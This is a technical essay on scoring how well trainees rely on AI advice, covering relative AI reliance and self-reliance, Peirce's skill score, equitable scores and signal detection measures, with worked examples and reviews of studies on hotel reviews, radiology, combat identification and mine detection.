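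In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. Asking participants for a first answer brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the ideal but lowered their accuracy. The two-step protocol may therefore correct how often trainees accept advice without helping them choose which advice to accept.

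### How the acceptance rate limits accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues work out what accuracy is possible at each rate of following the AI. They study advice that people see from the start, so they count a person as following the AI whenever the final answer matches the AI's, even if the person would have given that answer anyway. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a person follows it on 70%. The person's accuracy can be from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. If they follow it on 40%, their accuracy can be at most 70%, the same as the AI's.

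If the AI's accuracy is *a*, a person's final decisions can be more accurate than the AI's only if they follow its advice in more than 2*a* − 100% of cases. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, that is more than 80% of cases.

The same logic explains the Cautious trainee's score. They overrode 26 pieces of advice, but only 13 of the 41 were wrong, so at least 13 of their overrides had to be mistakes. Even if they had known exactly which advice was wrong, overriding that often would have limited them to a tie with the AI at 80.

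Equal gains in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow a 70%-accurate AI half the time and are right half the time. One new display makes them follow it in 30% of cases, another in 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first display, people choose which advice to follow as well as possible at that rate. With the second, they choose as badly as possible, since every override is a mistake. Their accuracy rises only because they follow the AI more often.

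Luck can also produce complementary performance, especially in a short exercise. If the AI is right on 6 of 10 questions and a student overrides it once, at random, there is a 40% chance that the student picks one of the 4 errors and finishes ahead of the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that with 100 questions, the same AI accuracy and 5 random overrides, the chance of finishing ahead is still about 31%.

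To measure how well people choose, Schoeffer and colleagues place a person's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible at their rate of following the AI, to 1, the best possible. This is sensible for advice shown at once, but it goes wrong in the running example by ranking blanket distrust above the Cautious and Balanced trainees. The trainee with blanket distrust ends up matching the AI in 59 cases. At that rate, accuracy can range from 39 to 79, so their 65 scores 0.65. The Cautious trainee gets 0.60 and the Balanced trainee 0.59. Blanket trust gets no score because only one result is possible.

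The student who ignored the AI scores highest because the scale counts good first answers as good reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a two-step protocol needs a different approach.

### The answer key and what was knowable

Even the ideal decision-maker in the running example gets 13 cases wrong. In 7 of them, the trainee and the AI were both wrong from the start. In the other 6, the answer more likely to be right turned out to be wrong. A trainee who made the same choices would lose points on all 13 cases without making an error of judgment.

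Under what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, accepting advice counts as appropriate only if the advice proves right. They object that nobody can know this at the time of the decision. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice is therefore scored as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the decision-maker had no way to tell the cases apart.

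They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person and overriding it otherwise. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) agrees that any definition has to allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

Suppose an engineer reports at 2200 that a bridge is sound, and an AI advises that the route is passable. The student first judged that it wasn't, but accepts the advice. The bridge collapses at 0530. The answer key counts this as accepting wrong advice, even though the student did nothing wrong by the strategy standard.

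However, strategy grading doesn't solve the problem of blanket policies. In the running example, accepting is the better choice in 30 of the 41 disagreement cases, so a trainee who always accepted the AI's advice would score 73%. Strategy grading also requires the instructor to decide what each file should have suggested to a careful reader, and other officers may read the same file differently.

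Over a long exercise, bad luck of this kind tends to even out between students, so the answer key is good enough for a total score. It is a poor basis for criticising a single decision. Before doing that, the instructor should check the file for what the student could have known. Planting a sign of each AI error in the file also makes the two standards agree more often.

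## Counting right acceptances and right overrides separately

Final accuracy adds right advice accepted to wrong advice overridden. In the running example, the AI was right in 28 of the 41 disagreement cases, so a trainee who always accepts its advice scores 28 on those cases, while one who always overrides it scores 13. Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting the two separately, dividing right acceptances by the number of disagreements in which the AI was right, and right overrides by the number in which it was wrong.

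Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of times the trainee switched to the right answer, as a share of the cases where the trainee was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of times the trainee kept the right answer, as a share of the cases where the trainee was first right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = right advice accepted / (right advice accepted + right advice overridden)

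RSR = wrong advice overridden / (wrong advice overridden + wrong advice accepted)

The Balanced trainee accepted 21 of 28 pieces of right advice and overrode 10 of 13 pieces of wrong advice, which gives a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.77.

| Response pattern | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blanket distrust | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Balanced trainee | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
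| Cautious trainee | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

A trainee can get a perfect score on relative AI reliance (RAIR) by always accepting the AI's advice, or on relative self-reliance (RSR) by always overriding it, so Schemmer and colleagues treat the two rates as a pair. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used RAIR and nine that used RSR, so at least one study did not use both.

The last column combines the pair into one score, the rate of accepting right advice minus the rate of accepting wrong advice. For the Balanced trainee, this is 75% minus 23%. A trainee who can't tell right advice from wrong will tend to accept both at the same rate, whether by tossing a coin or by accepting 30% of the advice at random. Such a trainee's score will average zero, though luck will push it a little above or below in any one exercise.

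The combined score passes both tests for a reliance score. Blanket policies score zero, and the Balanced trainee's score rises from 0.52 to 0.63 when extra practice replaces one wrong acceptance with a right one. The combined score also ranks the Cautious trainee above blanket trust, which final accuracy did not.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the same problem in weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, making 2,803 forecasts in all.

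| | Tornado | No tornado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce offered a solution that November in a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that some of the forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone guessing at random. The infallible forecaster's share of the total is the score. It works out as the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one):

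28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Peirce's score for tornado forecasts is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. To score a trainee, we replace tornadoes with right advice, and forecasting a tornado with accepting advice. The hit rate is then RAIR, the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR, and Peirce's score is RAIR + RSR − 1.

His imaginary forecasters also help explain what the number means. The Balanced trainee's record looks like that of someone who knew for certain whether the AI was right in 52% of the disagreement cases and accepted about half of the advice in the rest. The Cautious trainee's record looks like that of someone who knew in 42% of the cases and accepted only about 13% of the advice in the rest. This is only a way of picturing the score, because real trainees are rarely either certain or guessing.

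The two kinds of mistake lower the combined score by different amounts. Finley lost only 0.026 for 72 false alarms but 0.451 for 23 missed tornadoes, because tornadoes were rare. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, notes that with rare events the score comes close to the plain hit rate. The imbalance is milder in the running example, where accepting one piece of wrong advice lowers the score by 1/13, or 0.077, and overriding one piece of right advice lowers it by 1/28, or 0.036. An instructor who uses the combined score therefore treats a missed AI error as about twice as bad as a rejected good answer, whether or not that suits the operation.

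### Equitable scores

Forecasters call a score equitable if it gives the same expected result to everyone who guesses at random or always makes the same forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that such strategies are all equally unskilled, so it would be odd to score them differently.

This property also matters in practice. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) shows that a score without it will sometimes rank a guesser above a forecaster with real skill. Final accuracy does this when it gives blanket trust 80 and the Cautious trainee 78.

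Gandin and Murphy's original 1992 definition added a second condition, that the score be a weighted sum of the four counts in a table like Finley's, with weights that depend only on how often the event occurs. Only Peirce's score and its rescaled versions meet both conditions. Hogan and colleagues think the second can be dropped, which would admit other scores.

Some corrections for chance are not equitable. Gilbert's subtracted the number of hits a guesser could expect, and it gave Finley a score of 0.216, compared with 0.523 under Peirce's. Later forecasters rediscovered Gilbert's formula and named it the "equitable threat score". Hogan and colleagues show that it is not equitable, because a guesser's expected score is always above zero and drops below 0.01 only after about 30 forecasts. Many training exercises have fewer disagreement cases than that. A guesser's expected Peirce score is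 exactly zero for an exercise of any length, provided the exercise includes disagreements of both kinds.

A skilled trainee may still be able to game an equitable score. According to Hogan and colleagues, equitability stops a guesser from gaining by forecasting an event more or less often, but it doesn't guarantee the same for someone with skill. Kluepfel (2004), in *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service*, was less careful, telling a workshop that a clever forecaster can't game an equitable score.

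The running example shows that they are right to be careful. The careful reader of the case files, who accepted the AI's advice in the 18 supported and 12 unclear cases and overrode it in the 11 route-timing cases, had a final accuracy of 87, a RAIR of 0.93, an RSR of 0.69 and a combined score of 0.62. If the reader also overrides the 12 unclear cases, RAIR falls to 0.64 and RSR rises to 1. The combined score rises to 0.64, but final accuracy falls to 83.

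So a skilled trainee who knew the formula could gain 0.02 by getting four more answers wrong. The combined score works better as a diagnosis than as a target, and an instructor should report final accuracy next to it. Hogan and colleagues also advise reporting a measure of bias beside any measure of skill, which is a reason to report RAIR and RSR alongside their sum. The scores of 0.52 and 0.42 don't show that the Cautious trainee's problem is rejecting good advice.

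### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the two rates in an online experiment with 200 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The AI, a text classifier, was normally right 86% of the time. The researchers chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong, so its advice in the experiment was right half the time. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

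One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR (right advice accepted) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR (wrong advice overridden) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The bottom row is calculated from the published group means; Schemmer and colleagues do not report it. The verdict-only group accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, 29.6% and 28.1%. Someone who ignored the content of the reviews and accepted 29% of the advice at random would have produced much the same figures. Schemmer and colleagues took the group's RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves "to a high degree", and its low RAIR as severe under-reliance. But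 with acceptance rates this close, the high RSR reflects a habit of keeping first answers, and there is little sign that people detected the AI's errors.

The group's accuracy fits this reading, since it was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after. But the standard error on each rate is about 3 percentage points, so a small ability to discriminate could have gone unnoticed, and a group average near zero may hide a few people who discriminated well.

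The explanations look better on this calculation. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighted words did more than make people accept advice more often, because a general rise in acceptance would also have lowered RSR significantly. The group with explanations accepted 9.3 points more of the right advice and only 2.4 points more of the wrong advice, as we would expect if explanations helped people tell the two apart. But the evidence is weak, because the rise in RAIR was only just significant and, by a rough estimate, the 0.07 difference between the combined scores is about as large as its standard error.

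The experiment also shows why it helps to look at both rates when a course tries to build trust in an aid. People who trusted the AI more tended to accept more of both its correct and its incorrect advice, which gave them a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The two effects were about the same size (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05).

These percentages should not serve as norms for staff officers. People barely beat chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so most participants had little to check the advice against. Schemmer and colleagues add that giving a first answer may have anchored people to it and lowered RAIR.

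### Agreement and switch rates

Some researchers use simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of disagreement cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found five studies that used a third measure, the accuracy of final answers in disagreement cases only.

| Response pattern | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Accuracy in disagreement cases |
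| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket trust | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Blanket distrust | 59% | 0% | 32% |
| Balanced trainee | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Cautious trainee | 74% | 37% | 63% |

Agreement and switch rates can't distinguish right acceptances from wrong ones because they don't use an answer key. The Balanced trainee accepted 24 pieces of advice, 21 of which were right. A trainee who accepted all 13 pieces of wrong advice and 11 pieces of right advice would have the same agreement and switch rates, but a combined score of −0.61. Accuracy in disagreement cases uses the answer key, but blanket trust still scores higher on it than the Cautious trainee.

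Agreement can also be high when the AI has changed very few decisions. Campagner and colleagues found that radiologists' final readings of knee MRI scans matched the AI's 71% of the time, although the radiologists had switched to its answer in only 3% of decisions. In most of the other matches, they had agreed with the AI from the start.

### Odds ratios and measures of influence

The dominance view of reliance replaces RAIR and RSR with two odds ratios, for which lower is better. The first measures automation bias by comparing wrong advice accepted with wrong advice overridden. The second compares right advice overridden with right advice accepted, and measures what Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias and Casolin and colleagues call detrimental algorithmic aversion.

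For the Balanced trainee, self-anchoring bias is 7/93 divided by 21/79, or 0.28. For the Cautious trainee it is 1, because that trainee overrode and accepted right advice equally often. A trainee who always accepts advice gets a perfect zero for self-anchoring bias, and one who always overrides it gets a perfect zero for automation bias, so an instructor has to read these ratios together too.

Campagner and colleagues prefer them to RAIR and RSR partly because the denominators include every case, which they say can make the estimates less uncertain. This is doubtful, because the 59 agreement cases contain no choice between a right answer and wrong advice, so an instructor learns nothing about how the trainee makes that choice by adding more of them. The paper also wrongly equates an automation bias of 1 with an RSR of 0, which could mislead a reader converting between the measures. By the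 paper's own formula, an automation bias of 1 means that the person accepted wrong advice as often as they overrode it, which is an RSR of 0.5.

The MRI radiologists stand out on these ratios, with a self-anchoring bias of 6.94 and an automation bias of 0.02. Converted back to rates, these figures mean they accepted roughly one in seven pieces of right advice and one in fifty pieces of wrong advice. They had a high RSR and a low RAIR, like the people judging hotel reviews. But when they switched to the AI's answer, it was right about nine times in ten, so they were selective in a way the verdict-only group was not. Their combined score is still only about 0.12 because they rarely switched. Signal detection theory is needed to tell whether that score reflects weak discrimination or good discrimination combined with a strong lean against the AI.

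Campagner and colleagues also propose measures of influence, or how far the AI changed people's decisions or confidence. They applied these to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between final answers and the AI, minus the same figure for first answers. It was 0.27 for X-rays, 0.18 for electrocardiograms, 0.13 for endoscopy and about zero for MRI. The index measures persuasion regardless of whether the advice was good, so a trainee who always accepted the AI's advice would get the highest score available.

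Another of their measures, the appropriate reliance level, is meant to include the cases that RAIR and RSR discard, where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. People must rate their confidence before and after seeing the advice. They get credit for accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. When the AI agrees with them, they also get credit for becoming more confident in a right answer, and for becoming less confident in a wrong answer or dropping it.

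This idea is sensible for a staff course, because it's a real problem if a student becomes more confident in a mistake when the software makes the same one. It works less well as a grade. If confidence rises in half of the agreement cases and falls in the other half, the Balanced trainee scores 60.5 out of 100, blanket trust scores 57.5 and the Cautious trainee scores 55.5. A student who is already fully confident in a right answer gets no credit for it, because their confidence can't rise any further.

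Campagner and colleagues then adjust this level for chance to measure "appropriate influence". A person whose decisions were unrelated to the AI's would score zero. The results are hard to accept at face value. In a study of seven orthopaedists reading X-rays, AI advice halved the odds of an error and both bias ratios were about 0.2, yet appropriate influence was −0.22, nominally worse than chance.

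### What RAIR and RSR leave out

Seven of the Balanced trainee's 17 wrong final answers are mistakes that the AI also made. RAIR and RSR would each stay the same if there were 30 such cases, or none.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out shared errors for an ethical reason. They see a major difference between an AI talking someone out of a right answer and a person failing at a problem they couldn't have solved anyway. That is fair when the question is who or what caused an error. But an instructor who wants to know whether students check advice they already agree with should count shared errors separately and report them.

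Cases where someone drops an answer that the AI agrees with also go uncounted. The four invented trainees never do this, but real people do. The MRI radiologists changed 6% of their decisions and switched to the AI's answer in only 3%, so about half of their changes were away from an answer the AI had confirmed.

RAIR and RSR also miss some cases when questions have three or more options. von Felten and colleagues used both rates in an experiment with three possible diagnoses. If a participant switched from influenza to the AI's dengue fever when the patient had a cold, the case would count towards neither rate, because RAIR requires the AI to be right and RSR requires the first answer to be right. A student who always trusts the AI is therefore not penalized for these cases. One solution is to report how often students took the AI's wrong answer when their own was wrong too. A single number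 probably can't cover everything. Murphy notes that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle doubted in the 1880s that one could exist for three or more kinds of event, and that forecasters have since come to agree.

Comparisons between students also need care, because each student's first answers determine which cases count. The running example assumes 65 right first answers, which produces 28 disagreement cases where the AI is right and 13 where it is wrong. A better map reader with 85 right first answers would have 12 where the AI is right and 17 where it is wrong, if their mistakes were still independent of the AI's. Those 12 are probably the hardest questions in the exercise, where the student has the least knowledge to judge the advice by. If a student gets better at reading maps during a course, their RAIR could therefore fall even though they are no worse at using the aid.

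## Separating discrimination from a general lean for or against the AI

The Cautious trainee's combined score is 0.42, lower than the Balanced trainee's 0.52. Signal detection theory can show whether the difference comes from weaker discrimination or a stronger lean against the AI. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s to study how well an observer picks out a faint signal, such as a radar echo, from background noise.

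For reliance decisions, the signal is correct advice. The hit rate H is RAIR and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − RSR, as in Peirce's score.

### D-prime and the criterion

The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the trainee an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right advice follow a bell curve, and impressions of wrong advice follow another of the same width, centred lower. The trainee accepts advice whenever the impression is above some threshold.

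D-prime (d′) measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c measures response bias as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A trainee with a positive c leans towards overriding the AI, and one with a negative c leans towards accepting its advice.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive, and lower rates become negative. The function is NORM.S.INV in most spreadsheets. The Balanced trainee's hit rate of 21/28 gives z = 0.67, and the false-alarm rate of 3/13 gives z = −0.74, so d′ is 1.41 and c is 0.03.

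| Response pattern | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced trainee | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| Cautious trainee | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.43 | 0.71 |

The two trainees discriminate equally well and differ only in their lean. The combined score does not show this because, for any given d-prime, it falls as the lean, c, moves away from zero in either direction. An instructor who read the Cautious trainee's 0.42 as weaker judgment would give them practice at spotting errors, when they need to accept advice on less evidence.

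The radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' study of knee MRI scans rarely switched to the AI's answer. Their acceptance rates give a d-prime of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 1.6, which indicates fair discrimination but a very strong lean against the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the average rates of the group that saw only the AI's verdict give a d-prime of 0.04, which indicates almost no discrimination.

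Small counts make these numbers unstable. If the Cautious trainee had accepted two pieces of wrong advice instead of one, their d-prime would be 1.02.

### The best criterion

A criterion of zero is neutral, but it usually doesn't produce the most right answers. If most advice in disagreement cases is right, a trainee should accept some advice that looks slightly doubtful. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the shape of the two curves determines the best threshold.

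1. At the best threshold, accepting and overriding are equally likely to be right. If accepting were still the better choice there, the trainee should lower the threshold.
2. In the running example, right advice outnumbers wrong advice by 28 to 13. The two choices are therefore equally good where the right-advice curve is only 13/28, or 0.46, times as high as the wrong-advice curve.
3. For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of that height ratio at the threshold is d′ × c.
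4. So the best criterion is ln(13/28) / d′. For the Balanced trainee, that is −0.77 / 1.41, or −0.54.

With the same discrimination and this criterion, the Balanced trainee would accept about 25 of the 28 pieces of right advice and between five and six of the 13 pieces of wrong advice. Changing lean alone would therefore raise expected final accuracy from 83 to 84.4 for the Balanced trainee and from 78 to about 84.4 for the Cautious trainee.

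The best criterion means accepting 44% of the wrong advice, so it may not suit a course that teaches students to notice errors. It also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other.

The 13 and the 28 come from how accurate the trainee and the AI each are. If they make their errors independently, with accuracies p(trainee) and p(AI), the general formula is:

best c = ln{ [p(trainee) × (1 − p(AI))] / [(1 − p(trainee)) × p(AI)] } / d′

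When the trainee and the AI are equally accurate, the fraction is 1 and the best criterion is zero. The best criterion is negative when the AI is more accurate and positive when the trainee is more accurate, as in the model by Berger and colleagues. A student who improves at map reading should therefore become more reluctant to accept the same aid's advice, and an instructor shouldn't mark that change as a growing prejudice against the AI.

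### A false score for blanket trust

D-prime rises with discrimination. It goes from 1.41 to 1.81 when extra practice leads the Balanced trainee to replace one wrong acceptance with a right one. D-prime is harder to apply to the blanket policies.

A trainee with blanket trust has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1. The z of 1 is infinite, so d-prime is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Software usually avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, separately for right and wrong advice. The corrected hit rate is 28.5/29, or 0.983, and the false-alarm rate is 13.5/14, or 0.964. These give z values of 2.11 and 1.80, and a d-prime of 0.31.

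This trainee accepted everything but still gets a positive score for discrimination. This happens because half a case is a larger share of 13 than of 28, so the correction lowers the false-alarm rate more than the hit rate. A trainee who overrides everything gets −0.31 for the same reason. Another common correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n) for n cases, gives a trainee who accepts everything a score of 0.33.

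The simplest protection is for the software to check first whether the trainee accepted all the advice or none of it. If so, the report should give the counts and state that the trainee showed no discrimination, without printing a d-prime.

A better correction also removes the problem by adding amounts in proportion to how common each kind of case is, rather than the same amount to both. In the running example, the software adds 28/41 to the count of right advice accepted and twice that to the total of right advice, then 13/41 to the count of wrong advice accepted and twice that to the total of wrong advice. Both of the blanket-trust trainee's rates become 42/43, so d-prime is exactly zero. The instructor should apply the correction to everyone so that the scores are comparable. Doing so lowers the Balanced trainee's d-prime to 1.33 and the Cautious trainee's to 1.30.

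Neither step prevents luck from distorting d-prime when a trainee accepts or overrides almost all the advice. Suppose a trainee accepts 40 of 41 pieces of advice and overrides one at random. There is a 32% chance that the overridden advice is wrong, in which case even the better correction gives the trainee a d-prime of 0.69. The combined score for the same record is 0.08, which better describes one lucky override. This difference is a good reason to print the two scores side by side.

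Perfect records have a similar problem, because their score depends on the length of the exercise. With the usual correction, a trainee who accepts all 28 pieces of right advice and overrides all 13 pieces of wrong advice scores 3.92. In an exercise about half as long, with 14 pieces of right advice and 7 of wrong advice, a perfect record scores 3.37. An instructor shouldn't compare top scores from exercises of different lengths.

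### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas assume, as Berger and colleagues do, that impressions of right advice and wrong advice vary by the same amount. This assumption could easily fail for an AI planning aid, whose errors may include both absurd river crossings and mistakes that nobody could spot from the file. Impressions of wrong advice would then vary more than impressions of right advice.

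Suppose the wrong-advice curve is one and a half times as wide as the right-advice curve. A lenient trainee might accept 98% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d-prime of 2.0. A stricter trainee with the same impressions but a higher threshold might accept 69% and 16%, which gives a d-prime of 1.5. Their d-primes would differ even though the trainees differ only in lean. The finding that the Balanced and Cautious trainees discriminate equally well therefore depends on the assumption that the two curves are equally wide, which we can't test with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate.

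Testing this assumption requires graded answers, such as the optional percentage in the log for how likely the AI is to be right. The instructor can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates as if the trainee had accepted only advice rated 90% or higher, then repeat the calculation for 80%, 70% and so on. Plotting each hit rate against its false-alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming anything about the width of the bell curves.

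The running example has 28 × 13 = 364 ways to pair a piece of right advice with a piece of wrong advice. The area is the share of those pairs in which the trainee gave the right advice the higher percentage, counting ties as half. A trainee who writes "80%" every time gets 0.5, which is chance. If the equal-width assumption holds, a d-prime of 1.41 corresponds to an area of 0.84.

*Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compared old and new methods for two-choice experiments with confidence ratings and found that area-based measures were the most consistent for both discrimination and bias. An ordinary ROC area shows only discrimination, so the instructor still needs the acceptance rates to see a trainee's lean. If a course doesn't collect percentages, comparing d-prime only between trainees with a similar lean is safer.

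### Ten datasets of AI advice

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the pooled hit rate was 0.34 and the pooled false-alarm rate was 0.20, which implies a d-prime of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. The paper does not report these last two figures, but estimates discrimination and bias for each dataset. On this estimate, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned clearly against the AI. Their d-prime is not far above the 0.31 that the usual correction falsely gives to someone who accepts all advice.

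Pooling probably makes the figure a little too low, because averaging the rates of people with different leans reduces d-prime. For example, averaging the Balanced and Cautious trainees' rates gives a d-prime of 1.34, although neither scored below 1.41. Four of the ten datasets also rely on control-group estimates.

With discrimination this weak, a better lean can't help much. Every 100 cases included about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them. At the observed rates, people would end up with the right answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34. The best criterion for a d-prime of 0.43 is about −1.1, which means accepting 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice. That would raise the total to between 21 and 22, but accepting all the advice would give 21. People with the Balanced trainee's d-prime and the best lean for it would get 26. A course that only encourages people to trust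 a good aid more will therefore lead them to accept nearly all its advice, and further gains have to come from better discrimination.

The more important of the two problems differed by dataset. On hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people alone, Berger and colleagues found that people discriminated badly and took too little advice. Taking more advice would have been enough to make up the shortfall. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people already had little lean either way, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped.

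They found no clear pattern in how explanations affected either measure. They also found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers, although weak performers had more reason to lean towards the AI. That suggests people don't adjust their lean to their own ability without help.

The paper's main purpose was to test an alternative to advice called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody sees the AI's answer and a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with the AI. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues attribute the gap to people with advice discriminating too poorly and relying on the AI too little.

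Their pooled rates suggest that the lean caused most of the damage. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The same formulas give a d-prime of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for people with advice, but a criterion of −0.31 instead of 0.63. People who had already given an answer seem to have defended it, which the tie-breakers had no reason to do.

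### Measuring the threshold for the answer itself

Many experiments apply signal detection theory differently, treating something in the world, such as a mine on the seabed, as the signal and counting a hit when the person correctly reports it. D-prime measures how well the person does the task with the aid, and c measures how much evidence they want before reporting the signal. In the convoy exercise, this version of c would show how readily a student answers "passable", whatever the AI advised.

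*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* used this version to compare two ways of designing an aid. 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were included to mislead them. GPT-4 supplied the AI's output, which the researchers set to be right 70% of the time. Three groups received a recommendation, which came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fourth group had tools for examining the evidence but no recommendation, a design the researchers call hypothesis-driven. A control group had no AI.

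Neither accuracy nor d-prime differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold, c, did. It was lower than in the control group by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation added, and 0.21 with the exploration tools added. The difference for the hypothesis-driven design was 0.09, which was not significant. People who received recommendations therefore needed less evidence to say that a theme was present.

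The study describes the shift as a move towards a "liberal" bias, but it is liberal only relative to the control group. That group's criterion was about 1.16, so even the group with the largest shift still required strong evidence. Each person did only 10 training and 10 test trials, which is few for estimating either measure. The claim that experts are just as susceptible is weaker still, because the people who knew more about the task were all members of the public. They had a higher d-prime, but their criterion was no different. It would be worth checking whether staff officers who receive a recommended course of action also begin to accept weaker evidence for it.

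### Combat identification and mine detection

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in 200 slides of military terrain, with help from an automated or human aid. Afterwards, half of them learned how many errors the aid had made. Participants then rated the aid and chose whether to rely on it for 10 random trials. Those who knew the error count rated both kinds of aid more favourably. The choice can show only a general lean for or against the aid, because it covered all ten unseen trials at once and participants couldn't accept the aid's answer on one slide and reject it on another.

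Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated combat identification aid, meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a query to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. As Du and colleagues describe it, the answer "friendly" was always correct, but "unknown" could mean a friendly, hostile or neutral soldier. Wang and colleagues told half the participants how reliably "unknown" indicated an enemy.

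They measured reliance by comparing each participant's actual response bias with the best one. The signal is a hostile soldier, and a hit is shooting one. The best criterion (c) for targets marked "unknown" depends on how many of them are hostile, just as the best criterion for accepting advice depends on how much of it is right. In an invented example where both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for a participant with a d-prime of 1.5 is −0.27 if 60% of "unknown" targets are hostile, and −0.92 if 80% are. A participant whose actual c is −0.3 in both conditions relies about the right amount on the weaker aid (60%) and too little on the stronger one (80%).

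This method doesn't need a first answer, which a soldier with a rifle has no time to record. It also compares the soldier's lean with the lean the aid warrants, instead of assuming that a neutral lean is right. Du and colleagues report that participants who knew the aid's reliability had better trust and reliance. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a related pattern from earlier research, in which people shift their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough.

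A follow-up experiment showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, each either combined with the rest of the display or separate from it. Bryant (2009) summarises the Canadian defence research programme behind this work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, and reports that a graphic that degraded as the aid's reliability fell improved discrimination between targets. Combining it with the rest of the display made reliance on the aid more appropriate.

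Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, varied the aid's lean. They asked 70 people from a university community to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Its accuracy stayed at 83%, with a d-prime of about 2, while the kind of error it made varied.

| Aid setting | Mines missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Boxes that marked a real mine |
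| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low false-alarm rate | 11 | 6 | 87% |
| High false-alarm rate | 5 | 12 | 79% |

Before each block of trials, only one of the two groups was told which setting the aid was on and what to expect from it. In the uninformed group, the average criterion fell from 1.12 with the low setting to 1.01 with the high one, so people reported mines more readily when the aid did. In the informed group, it fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. The informed group also trusted the aid more.

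Knocton and colleagues take this as support for telling operators about an aid's false-alarm rate. The information steadied people's lean, but that didn't necessarily make it better, and the experiment didn't compare it with the best available lean. The information also didn't improve discrimination. People were right 81% and 82% of the time with the aid on its two settings, and 84% in their second block without it, so on average they would have done about as well with the aid switched off.

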